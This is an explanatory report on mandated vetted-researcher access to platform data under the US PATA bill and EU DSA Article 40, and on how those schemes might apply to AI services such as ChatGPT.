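# Vetted Researcher Access to Platform Data as a Model for Outside Access to AI Systems

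## How mandated researcher access arose and was first proposed for AI

Under vetted researcher access, the law requires a company to open internal data to outside researchers whom a public authority has approved for one stated project. So far, lawmakers have designed it for social media and similar services. The European Union provides for it in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), its 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, and researchers have been able to apply for non-public data under that article since 29 October 2025. In the United States, it is the core of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA), a Senate bill that its sponsors first circulated in 2021 and that Congress has not enacted. AI developers also keep much of their training data, test results and usage records private, and since 2023 US senators have raised the platform schemes as a possible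 template for AI. How well the schemes would suit AI depends on who approves the researchers, what the company must open and what happens if it refuses.

The case for such laws starts from unequal access to information. A social media company can look up what each user saw, how its ranking system chose it and what its own experiments found, while outsiders can see only public pages and whatever the company releases. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online Harms*, gives a current example. Meta agreed in August 2026, subject to court approval, to new protections for American teenagers, including default time limits and restrictions on late-night use. Finding out whether the limits work means comparing how teenagers used the services before and after, which requires records that Meta holds.

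For years researchers relied on tools that the companies offered voluntarily. Twitter (now X) gave academics free use of its API, a software channel for pulling posts in bulk, and Meta ran CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool. Because both tools were voluntary, the companies could close them without anyone else's consent. Twitter withdrew the free research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024. Brandon Silverman, who founded and ran CrowdTangle, now backs PATA.

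Researchers can also use automated tools to collect public pages themselves, but the platform may sue them. In *Knight Institute Welcomes the Introduction of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes journalists and researchers working "under the threat of serious legal liability". A statute therefore has to compel platforms to release data that outsiders cannot reach and protect outsiders who collect data that is already public.

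Auditors, regulators and researchers may all want to look inside a company. An auditor typically works under contract, often at the company's expense, and judges whether the company meets an existing standard. A regulator can demand documents and punish a refusal, but it looks for breaches of the law and may keep what it learns confidential. A researcher chooses the question, does not work for the company and publishes the answer, so research is the most likely of the three to find a harm that no standard or rule covers yet. Such research also makes companies nervous, because they control neither the question nor the conclusion.

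### What PATA would require

Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the latest version of the bill, S. 3292, on 1 December 2025 (U.S. Senate, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, 2025). Coons argues that Big Tech must not be left to "grade its own homework" (Senator Coons's office, *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency*, 2026).

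The bill would cover services with at least 50 million unique monthly users in the United States in most months of the year. According to PRIA's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, a legislative tracker's summary, the service must also let people open accounts, host content that users create, and mainly serve user interaction and advertising. A chatbot fits this description poorly because its users mostly read what the model produces rather than what other users have posted.

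Summaries of S. 3292 agree on the main points with the version of June 2023, S. 1876, and the full text of that earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023), shows how the machinery would run. Two federal agencies share the work. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across the sciences, judges the project. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition regulator, handles privacy, security and enforcement. An application would go through these steps:

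1. A researcher at a US university or nonprofit organisation applies to the NSF. The proposal has to name everyone who will use the data, and an institutional review board (a research ethics committee) must have approved the study, unless it is exempt or outside the board's remit.
2. The NSF reviews the proposal for scientific merit. The project must be in the public interest, noncommercial and about activity on a platform.
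3. The NSF, in consultation with the FTC, decides which data the project needs. The platform must be able to supply them without undue burden, the request must be proportionate, and the researcher must have no other way to get them.
4. The FTC reviews the privacy and security risks and sets safeguards for both sides. These can include encryption, formats that prevent researchers from identifying individuals, logs of every access or keystroke, and a secure room or virtual environment in which the work has to happen.
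5. The platform can comment, and can appeal on the grounds that it cannot provide the data, that access would open serious security or privacy holes, or that the safeguards are too weak.
6. The platform provides access. Before the researcher publishes, the FTC checks the analysis for personal information and trade secrets.

Whatever their project, researchers could not obtain direct messages between users, biometric information such as voiceprints, or precise location. Excluding messages protects privacy but hinders research on grooming and harassment, which often take place in direct messages.

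The 2023 text also bars anyone affiliated with a police or intelligence agency from qualifying as a researcher, and bars government bodies from asking researchers for the data afterwards. Without the second rule, the state could use an approved study to obtain user records without a warrant, and platforms would have a good reason to resist every request.

PATA would grant two immunities. The first would prevent a platform that complies with the Act from being sued merely for releasing data to an approved project. The second, a safe harbour (a rule that shields people acting in good faith from legal action), would protect journalists and researchers who collect public information on their own, without NSF approval. Under the 2023 text, they could use automated collection, data that users donate through a browser extension, or accounts set up for research. In return, they would have to inform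 the public on a matter of public concern, take reasonable steps to protect users' privacy, avoid misleading users and not burden the platform's systems. Coons has also tried to advance this part separately, through a 2025 draft amendment that would add a research safe harbour to S. 1829, a U.S. Senate bill on child sexual exploitation.

If a platform withheld approved data, the FTC could treat the refusal as an unfair or deceptive practice and seek penalties. The researcher or the university could also ask a federal district court to order the data's release. A platform could cut off a project midway only if it reasonably believed that the researcher had broken the safeguards, and it would then have to notify the FTC, which would review the decision. Researchers could face civil or criminal enforcement for breaching the safeguards, even through negligence. BillTrack50, another bill tracker,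 also lists civil and criminal penalties in its summary of the 2025 bill.

A researcher whose project the NSF has approved can sue for the data, but an applicant it rejects cannot challenge that decision in court, because the bill bars judicial review of approval decisions. Platforms cannot challenge approvals in court either. The bar avoids years of litigation over individual projects, but it leaves much to the judgement of two agencies whose leaders the president appoints.

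Platforms would also have to publish some information for everyone, not only vetted researchers. PRIA's summary lists an advertising library that keeps each ad for a year after it was last shown, a repository of posts seen by at least 10,000 people or posted by accounts with at least 25,000 followers, reports at least every six months on ranking and recommendation systems, and statistics on content moderation.

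The bill has changed considerably since the first draft, mostly in the platforms' favour. The 2021 draft applied to platforms with at least 25 million monthly users, according to a section-by-section guide from Senator Coons's office, and would have created a dedicated transparency office inside the FTC. It also threatened a heavier penalty. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, and Tech Policy Press' *Document* describes how the draft would have amended it to expose platforms that failed to hand over approved data. Only university researchers qualified at first, as the Center for Democracy & Technology noted when it compared PATA with other access bills (CDT, 2022).

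The first formal bill, the U.S. Senate's *To support research about the impact of digital communication platforms on society* (2022), was introduced on 21 December 2022 and doubled the threshold to 50 million. Platforms that refused would still "face the threat of liability", Lima wrote in the *Washington Post*. Later versions opened access to nonprofit researchers. In June 2023 the sponsors dropped the Section 230 penalty, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*, and left enforcement to the FTC and the courts.

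S. 3292 has still not come to a vote. It gained a third sponsor, Pennsylvania Republican David McCormick, in January 2026, according to PRIA.

In August 2026, Modern Action still listed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act as in the Senate Commerce Committee, with no vote scheduled. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, as the 2022 and 2023 versions did.

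### The First Amendment objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Policy Soup's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, another tracker's analysis of the bill, lists compelled speech among the legal risks that could deter lawmakers from passing it without revisions. The objection is that deciding which posts to show, demote or remove resembles editing, so a law that makes a platform account for those decisions forces it to speak on a contested subject. On this view, the prospect of hostile scrutiny may also push the platform towards the decisions that officials prefer. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), finding that California probably could not make platforms report how they define and treat categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

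Defenders of disclosure rely on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let a state require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its own services, provided the rule served to prevent deception and was not unduly burdensome. Courts disagree about how far that reasoning applies beyond advertising. The reasoning fits PATA's vetted channel fairly well, since the platform would give existing records to named people without expressing a view on the records. The public reports on moderation are much closer to the California rule. The 2023 text has a severability clause, so a court could strike down the reporting requirement and keep the research channel.

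Researchers also have a free speech concern, because a federal agency would review their work before publication. The agency could look only for personal information and trade secrets, but a company may well claim that the workings of its ranking system are a trade secret. The Knight institute still supports the bill. In a statement, Johnson praises the safe harbour but does not address the compelled-speech question.

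### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

PATA entered the AI debate at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, six months after the release of ChatGPT. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI. Much of the discussion in the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), was about regret over social media. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now had to do better. He said AI companies should have to test their systems, disclose known risks and "allow independent researcher access".

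Marcus made a more specific request in his opening statement. He asked that independent scientists get access to AI systems before wide release, "as part of a clinical trial like safety evaluation", and said the world might eventually need a neutral international body for AI safety, like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He mentioned neither PATA nor the DSA in his spoken or prepared statement. His proposal also differs in kind from both. Under PATA, vetted researchers study a service that millions of people already use, and their findings do not decide whether the service may operate. In a clinical trial, researchers gather evidence before the product is released, and a regulator can refuse to approve it.

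Altman told the senators that OpenAI already brought in outside experts and had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, its newest model, before release. These experts had access by invitation, much like the access that platform researchers had just lost. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for concrete rules, Altman also supported compulsory checks: a licensing agency, safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits. Marcus proposed a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's, an agency able to recall products, and money for safety research. Both proposals centred on regulators and auditors, and neither gave researchers a right to pursue their own questions.

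Altman resisted the comparison with social media before anyone mentioned PATA. Senator Amy Klobuchar had asked what OpenAI would do about election misinformation, after ChatGPT drafted a tweet sending voters to an invented address. Altman replied that the social media frame was tempting, "but this is not social media". A person uses ChatGPT alone, as a tool, and can check or change the result, which spreads only if somebody posts it elsewhere. The distinction is sound, and it explains why a law written for feeds and viral posts would miss much of what matters in a chatbot. But it hardly weakens the case for outside access. Altman also said that OpenAI could detect a user generating such tweets in bulk. Outsiders cannot, because there is no public feed to watch, so they depend on the company's records even more than social media researchers do.

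A few minutes later Klobuchar described PATA as a bill to give researchers access to social media algorithms and data, and asked Marcus whether it would be helpful, yes or no. Marcus didn't answer yes or no, and spoke about AI rather than platforms, saying that transparency was "absolutely critical" and that scientists needed to know more about the data and how the models work, and to have access to them. The exchange is evidence that a sponsor of PATA and a prominent AI scientist both wanted outside access, but weaker evidence that Marcus endorsed the bill or its procedure as a template.

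Senator Coons, who spoke soon afterwards, cited the bill as a warning. He said Congress had struggled even to open up social media algorithms and must not be as late with generative AI. The 2022 bill had indeed lapsed in January, and its successor would not be introduced for another three weeks.

Marcus came closer to the platform model in written replies to the senators that June, adding that outside experts must be able to request more data. Under that rule, a company could not limit experts to the data it chose to show. On 8 June 2023 Coons reintroduced PATA, with Klobuchar and Blumenthal among the sponsors. The bill still covered only platforms where users interact with one another's content, so it excluded AI models.

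## Applying for platform data under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to platform data, which the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Under Article 40(12), a researcher who wants public data, such as posts anyone can read, applies directly to the company. Under Article 40(4), a researcher who wants internal data applies to a national regulator, which vets the researcher and then demands the data from the company. Both routes cover only platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Both also require the research to concern a systemic risk, the DSA's term for large-scale harms such as damage to elections, minors or media pluralism.

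The public-data route is easier to start. Nonprofit groups that are not research organisations can qualify, and no regulator has to approve the project first. But the company itself judges whether an applicant meets the conditions and builds the tool that supplies the data, so it has many chances to obstruct access. The vetted route takes that judgement away from the company, but the procedure takes much longer.

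### From application to data

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act, sets the procedure for requesting internal data. Researchers start an application on the DSA data access portal, a Commission website where researchers, regulators and companies hold accounts. Each company must also publish a catalogue that describes its data and suggests how to deliver each kind. Researchers may ask for data that the catalogue leaves out, and at present they often have to. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a September 2026 talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, in which the catalogues came across as "underdeveloped and highly superficial".

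To become a vetted researcher, an applicant has to meet the seven conditions of Article 40(8), which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* also lists:

1. **Affiliation.** The applicant belongs to a research organisation, such as a university or a nonprofit institute whose main purpose is research.
2. **Independence.** The applicant is free of commercial interests.
3. **Funding.** The application discloses who pays for the research.
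4. **Security.** The applicant can keep the data safe and confidential, and explains how.
5. **Necessity.** The research needs the data requested, for the period requested, and the request is proportionate.
6. **Purpose.** The research will help people understand systemic risks in the EU or assess measures against them.
7. **Publication.** The applicant commits to publishing the results free of charge within a reasonable time after finishing.

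None of the seven conditions covers scientific quality, which the National Science Foundation would judge under PATA. Applicants can attach a funder's evaluation if they have one.

Every EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises online services. The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base always decides on the application, and researchers can apply to it directly. According to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*, researchers in the EU may instead apply to their home coordinator, which forwards the application with an initial assessment. Researchers outside the EU can also apply, but they have no home coordinator to help them. Most very large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so most applications end up with the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán.

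The deciding coordinator has 80 working days from submission, nearly four months, to send the company a reasoned request or tell the researcher why it will not. It may consult independent experts and data protection authorities. In justified cases it may take longer, provided it gives reasons and a new date. The delegated act does not limit the length of the extension.

A reasoned request is the formal demand for data. It states what the company must provide, how, and when access starts and ends. The coordinator posts a public overview of the request on the portal, so later applicants can see what has worked. Irish law also requires the company to provide access once the regulator issues the request (*Broadcasting Act 2009*, 2009, consolidated by the Law Reform Commission).

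The company then has 15 days to request an amendment, arguing either that it does not have the data or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has 15 days to decide. Claiming trade secrets does not exempt a company from the duty to provide access. The recitals of the delegated act, which guide its interpretation, treat commercial considerations as a reason to change how the company delivers the data, for example with stricter confidentiality, rather than as an automatic ground for refusal.

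If the company still disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation, which the coordinator may decline. The two sides must agree on a mediator and begin within 20 working days of the request. The talks can last 40 more, and the company pays for them. The coordinator must tell the researcher about the mediation but need not invite them to join. If the talks fail, the coordinator's ruling stands. Either side can go to court at any point, and lawyers at Matheson, writing on Mondaq, expect that companies could challenge a reasoned request through the appeal routes in Irish broadcasting law.

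A company that uses every step can stretch the process to 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months, not counting any extension or court case. A researcher studying an election would then get the data long after the vote.

The coordinator decides case by case how the data reach the researcher. The company may send them through a suitable interface for the researcher to store. For sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a controlled system in which researchers analyse the data without taking a copy away. The company or a third party can run it. The operator must give each researcher a separate login, keep records of access and provide enough computing power for the project.

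The company must also supply codebooks, changelogs and whatever else the researcher needs to understand the data. It cannot restrict the use of standard analytical tools or set its own deletion requirements if that would hinder the research, unless the reasoned request includes those restrictions. Without these rules, a company could technically comply by handing over data that researchers couldn't use.

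When the project ends, researchers must publish their results, subject to the privacy rights of the people in the data. The delegated act does not require a regulator to check the manuscript first, whereas under PATA the Federal Trade Commission would check it.

### What researchers can request

The European Commission gives examples in the delegated act, and says that the range may change over time:

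- profiles, networks of relationships, and records of what individual users saw and engaged with
- comments and other interactions
- data about recommendations, including the data that personalise them
- data about advertising and profiling, including the cost per click
- tests of new features before release, including A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions to different groups of users and compares the results
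- content moderation systems and their changelogs, and archives of moderated posts and accounts
- prices, quantities and characteristics of goods or services sold through the platform

A/B tests are especially useful because they are real experiments and can show cause and effect, which observation from outside rarely can.

Unlike PATA, the delegated act bars no category of data outright. Instead, the coordinator weighs each request, and EU data protection law requires applicants to name a legal basis for handling personal data. This is more flexible than a fixed list of exclusions, but applicants must do much more work to justify their requests.

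### The refused application about TikTok

Goanta and Iamnitchi describe their failed application in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how money drives political content. Their example was the 2024 Romanian presidential election, in which hidden influencer marketing and political live streams on TikTok seem to have boosted some candidates unfairly. The Commission had opened an investigation into TikTok and election risks in December 2024.

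They asked for public data that was hard to obtain because of faults in TikTok's API, such as posts under particular hashtags or from particular accounts. They also asked for internal data: reshares that TikTok tracks outside its own service, content that users had reported, and the guidelines for enforcing its community standards.

The team filed with the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened and a day before the delegated act took effect. On 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, Coimisiún na Meán refused the application because it failed five of the seven points. The regulator wanted better evidence about the applicants, their safeguards and their need for the data. By elimination, the application passed on funding and purpose, so the topic was not the problem.

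The failure on affiliation shows how formal the process is. Both universities employed the researchers full time, but the team had sent documents that were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had expected Dutch administrative law to apply to an application filed in the Netherlands, but the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion and Irish law governed the decision.

The delegated act and the team's own account suggest what a stronger file would contain:

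| Weak point | A stronger file would contain |
|---|---|
| Status as researchers | An employment contract or similar proof for every applicant, in a language the deciding regulator accepts |
| Independence from commercial interests | A declaration about this particular project, consistent with a full list of funders, amounts and dates |
| Security and confidentiality | A data protection impact assessment, a letter from each university committing it to named safeguards, and a proposed way of delivering the data |
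| Need for the data and time frames | For each type of data, the question it answers, the dates it must cover, and evidence that the API or another source is inadequate |
| Publication | A plan of what the team will publish and how it will protect the people in the data |

A team from several universities would also need a contract between them, covering common security standards and who is liable if data leak.

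Goanta and Iamnitchi drew four lessons. Article 40 is a legal procedure whose outcome can be challenged in court, so an application needs more proof than a grant proposal. The university is in effect the applicant, and it has to involve its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Researchers should apply only when they are ready, because weak applications also take up space in a long queue. The process will not replace the free APIs that researchers have lost, because the burden of proof is too high for everyday use.

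The authors accept most of that burden, arguing that access to such sensitive data calls for strict safeguards. Their argument seems right for the reported content they wanted, which could expose both the people who posted it and the people who complained. It is less convincing for public posts that a faulty API fails to return. If TikTok's public-data tool had worked properly, the team could have left those posts out of the vetted application, making it smaller and simpler.

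They also applied before the Dutch and Irish regulators had published much of their guidance, partly to test the system. The rejection of their application is therefore good evidence of what the Irish regulator demands, but poor evidence of how often well-prepared applications will fail.

### Applications and results so far

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), which followed a meeting that day with coordinators and companies. Most applications sought data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. The Commission said the applications were being assessed and gave no number for refusals, although the Irish regulator had refused the application for TikTok data three months earlier. At the meeting,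 the companies reported on their catalogues and promised to cooperate.

Nobody had received any data by then. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that a Commission official confirmed this the following day and said that the process was improving as guidance developed. Four months later, on 16 September 2026, Weller told the Hamburg audience that coordinators had still not approved any applications under Article 40(4), as Bruns recorded. Almost eleven months after the portal opened, coordinators had therefore issued no reasoned request, and no company had yet had to decide whether to comply with one.

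Some delay was inevitable, because the first applications could not have led to a decision much before February 2026 and most of the 49 probably came later. But the 80-day limit would have expired by mid-September for every application in the May count, unless the coordinators extended it. Weller described coordinators going through several rounds of questions with researchers before they consider approval. This may well produce better files, but it means applicants can learn little about the real wait from the legal time limit.

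Applicants pay for all this work in advance. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that few researchers have ready access to the officers and lawyers they need, and that these specialists would need training in Article 40, Irish administrative law and platforms' terms of service. Weller also lists data management plans and compliance with ISO 27001 and 27002, two international information security standards, as requirements. Researchers comparing several platforms must apply separately for each one.

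The delegated act provides no money for any of it. It requires the company to pay for mediation but does not specify who pays when a third party runs the secure environment. A grant could cover these costs, but a funder would have to commit money to a project that may never get its data. Even successful applicants may struggle to publish in the usual way, because peer reviewers could not see the data or repeat the analysis. Large universities with legal departments can take these risks more easily than small ones, which may narrow the range of questions that researchers ask. GESIS has begun advising applicants, which should help those without their own specialists.

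### Fines and investigations

National coordinators vet the researchers, but the Commission is ultimately responsible for making companies comply. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, as *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) notes in a case about scam advertisements. So far its enforcement on researcher access has concerned public data under Article 40(12), because no company has yet received a reasoned request that it could refuse.

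The main case is against X, which the Commission fined €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* lists the fine among the law's main developments. The grounds were the deceptive design of X's blue checkmark, the poor transparency of its advertising, and its handling of researchers' access to public data. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the full decision (European Commission, 2026) in January 2026. In it, the Commission found that after 9 November 2023 X read the eligibility rules for researchers too narrowly, handled and answered applications badly, gave approved researchers too little data for too short a time, and put needless obstacles in the process.

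Article 40(12) leaves these powers with the company, and X had used each of them to keep researchers out. A fine alone would not reopen access, so the DSA also requires a company in this position to submit an action plan that includes an independent audit of how it carries out the plan. The Commission accepted X's plan in July 2026. The plan will have worked if X approves more researchers and gives them enough data.

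Meta and TikTok face similar complaints. On 24 October 2025, days before the vetted route opened, the Commission preliminarily found that both had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to the Society for Computers and Law's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), their procedures and tools were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. The TikTok applicants had made the same complaint.

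Meta has since settled other parts of its case. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made binding the company's promises on reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation decisions, but its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* does not mention researchers. The Commission closed two further lines of inquiry the same day, and The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) does not include researcher access among the parts that continue. The Commission may therefore have dropped its researcher-access complaint against Meta, though this is not in either source. The case against TikTok appears to remain open.

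The Commission has also settled one case on researcher access without a fine, by accepting commitments from the shopping platform AliExpress.

### The charge of censorship

US officials and Republican lawmakers object to the DSA as a whole. In a July 2025 staff report, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee argued that the law pushes American companies to censor lawful speech worldwide, because platforms tend to apply one set of moderation rules everywhere. When the Commission fined X, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it an attack on American platforms and the American people. Later that month, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed the DSA, and leaders of groups that monitor online hate and disinformation. The bans give researchers who work or travel in the United States a reason to hesitate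 before using the law.

The Commission replied that its decision on X was about transparency and had nothing to do with censorship. This describes the decision accurately, since none of the three grounds required X to remove or demote a post, and Article 40 obliges companies only to disclose data.

The critics have a better argument about the research's possible consequences. The delegated act describes researchers' findings as useful for enforcing the DSA, which obliges very large services to reduce systemic risks, including harm to civic discourse. A study that found such harm could add to the pressure on a platform to demote lawful political posts, a concern similar to the First Amendment objection to PATA. But researchers can also use their access to look for censorship. They can request archives of moderated posts, which would let them measure how much lawful speech a platform takes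 down.

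## Requesting data about ChatGPT from January 2027

From January 2027, researchers will be able to use Article 40 to request data about ChatGPT. According to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026. It is the first generative AI service in the law's strictest tier. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has four months from notification to comply, and the Commission gives the deadline as January 2027. Some press reports give an earlier deadline, such as Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, which puts it at the end of November, only three months after the designation.

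OpenAI has its EU base in Ireland, so Coimisiún na Meán will decide on the applications. No coordinator or court has yet applied Article 40 to a chatbot, so any forecast of what researchers will obtain depends on how one interprets the law.

### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains that the DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries on any subject, searches in principle all websites, and returns "results in any format". The wording on format matters because ChatGPT writes an answer with links, while Google traditionally returned a list. The European Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts in several ways, including by searching the web, and concluded that it met the definition.

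The EU's AI Act supports this reading. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites the Act's Recital 119, which describes how a search engine can be provided through a chatbot that searches websites and combines what it finds into a single answer. OpenAI did not contest the label, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026).

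The weak point is the word "intermediary", which normally means a company that carries or stores other people's content. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University questions whether a service that generates its own text is neutral in that sense. Classing ChatGPT as a platform would have made the problem worse. Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that, because platform law protects companies from liability for what their users post, the label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers were third-party material.

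ChatGPT clearly had enough users to meet the threshold. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT search averaged 159.1 million monthly EU users in the six months to March 2026, more than three times the number required. OpenAI's help page, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, lists 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. Both figures cover only the search function.

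### Search alone, or ordinary chat as well

The law is unclear about ChatGPT conversations that don't involve a web search. ChatGPT, rather than the user, determines automatically when a question needs one. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it searches for 46% of queries, which would leave the legal status of about half of its use unclear.

On the narrow reading, which Stan takes from Politico's reporting, the DSA covers a request to name the candidates in a local election but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for, although misinformation could appear in both. OpenAI also used narrow wording when it told PYMNTS, in *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA".

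Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue for a wider reading. Article 34 requires a very large service to assess risks from its own design and its "related systems", and they think the chat function may qualify as a related system. Even if it does not, they argue, Article 34 allows a broader look at the model, because its training data and the way it ranks output affect the information people receive. Either argument would help researchers, since Article 40(4) covers research into the risks listed in Article 34.

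The Commission has said it can investigate "any related system" where applicable, as the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) also reports, but it did not name one in its announcement. Researchers do not automatically have the same powers as the Commission.

Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social networking but not its messaging. The comparison helps OpenAI at least as much as it helps researchers, because it shows that part of an app can stay outside the designation. But Snapchat users know when they are sending a private message, whereas ChatGPT users type everything into the same box, and a single conversation can move in and out of search.

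Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT acts as a search engine even offline, because it answers from what it learned from much of the internet. That stretches the definition, which requires a search of websites. The related-system argument is safer because it holds even if ordinary chat is not search. Coimisiún na Meán may have to take a position as soon as an applicant asks for chat data.

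### What counts as data

Article 40 gives researchers access to "data", but neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines the word. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examines how companies interpreted it in a 2024 consultation and in their later data catalogues. In the consultation, Booking.com and Amazon argued that it should mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to sharing raw data. Meta said companies should not have to create new data, for instance by building tools to log it. In the catalogues, TikTok and Amazon mostly list metrics, whereas Zalando, a fashion retailer, includes A/B tests and documents about moderation.

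The gap matters more for a chatbot than for a social network, where much of what researchers want already exists as records of posts, views and removals. ChatGPT writes a new answer each time, so a researcher who wants to know how it would answer the same question for users in two regions may have to run a test. On Meta's reading, OpenAI could refuse because the test would create new data. If OpenAI never logged the pages ChatGPT fetched but left out of an answer, it could also say it has no record of them. Some records will disappear before a coordinator can decide, since OpenAI keeps temporary chats for only 30 days, according to Lorente and Gardhouse.

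There is a good argument for a broad reading. *Seeing in the dark*, an article on the DSA's access rules, argues that outsiders who do not know how a system works cannot specify in advance which data they need, so they may need data about the whole system. The same applies to ChatGPT, whose answers depend on the model, its instructions and its search tools. But the necessity condition limits how exploratory a request can be.

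The public-data route will help researchers less than it does on social media, because most ChatGPT conversations are private. Researchers could probably study public custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users configure and share. They will need the vetted route for most questions about how people actually use ChatGPT.

### AlgorithmWatch's request to Google

The nearest precedent is a request for data about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, made the request in late October 2025, in the first week of the new rules. It asked for data on how many people still visited websites after a search and how many stayed on Google reading the summaries. It argued that news organisations could lose the traffic that pays for their work, which would threaten media pluralism. Google said it had assessed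 the risks of the feature, but AlgorithmWatch could not see the details.

The group sent its request to the German coordinator, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*. In February 2024, on the day Article 40(4) was supposed to take effect, it had already submitted a request about chatbots and the European Parliament elections. The procedure was not in place until 20 months later, well after the elections.

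Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access for this investigation, but AlgorithmWatch's own pages mention only a request. Bruns recorded that coordinators had approved no applications by mid-September 2026, so Google could not have received a reasoned request for the data by then.

AlgorithmWatch has studied which AI results Google shows for three German state elections held in September 2026. *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the main finding was that Google's behaviour was opaque and hard to follow. Outsiders can observe when a summary appears, but only Google knows how many people read it without clicking further.

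The request is still a good model for one about ChatGPT. Its question is narrow and concerns a risk that the DSA names, and researchers could answer it using traffic totals, without revealing what any individual searched for.

### A request about news sources before an election

Suppose a university team wants to know which news sources ChatGPT search cites to people in Poland before the parliamentary election due in autumn 2027. It might ask for:

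| Data | What the team could learn |
|---|---|
| Daily counts of election-related answers that used search, with the websites cited | Which outlets people see, and whether a few dominate |
| Clicks on each cited website | How many readers the outlets gain |
| For a sample of answers, the pages that ChatGPT fetched but did not cite | Whether an outlet was missing from the search results or lost out later |
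| Changelogs and A/B tests of how ChatGPT selects sources | Whether a change by OpenAI shifted the citations |
| A list of publishers that supply content directly | Whether ChatGPT cites OpenAI's partners more often |

The last item matters because ChatGPT search draws on both outside search providers and content from OpenAI's partners, as Lorente and Gardhouse note.

The application could cite two systemic risks, harm to media pluralism and harm to elections. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's own risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT's citations affect publishers' visibility. The team could add evidence that readers rarely click through to the sources. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites an industry figure that click-through rates from AI chatbots are 95.7% lower than from traditional search. The article got the figure through a publishers' trade group, which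 has a stake in the issue, so the team should not rely on it alone.

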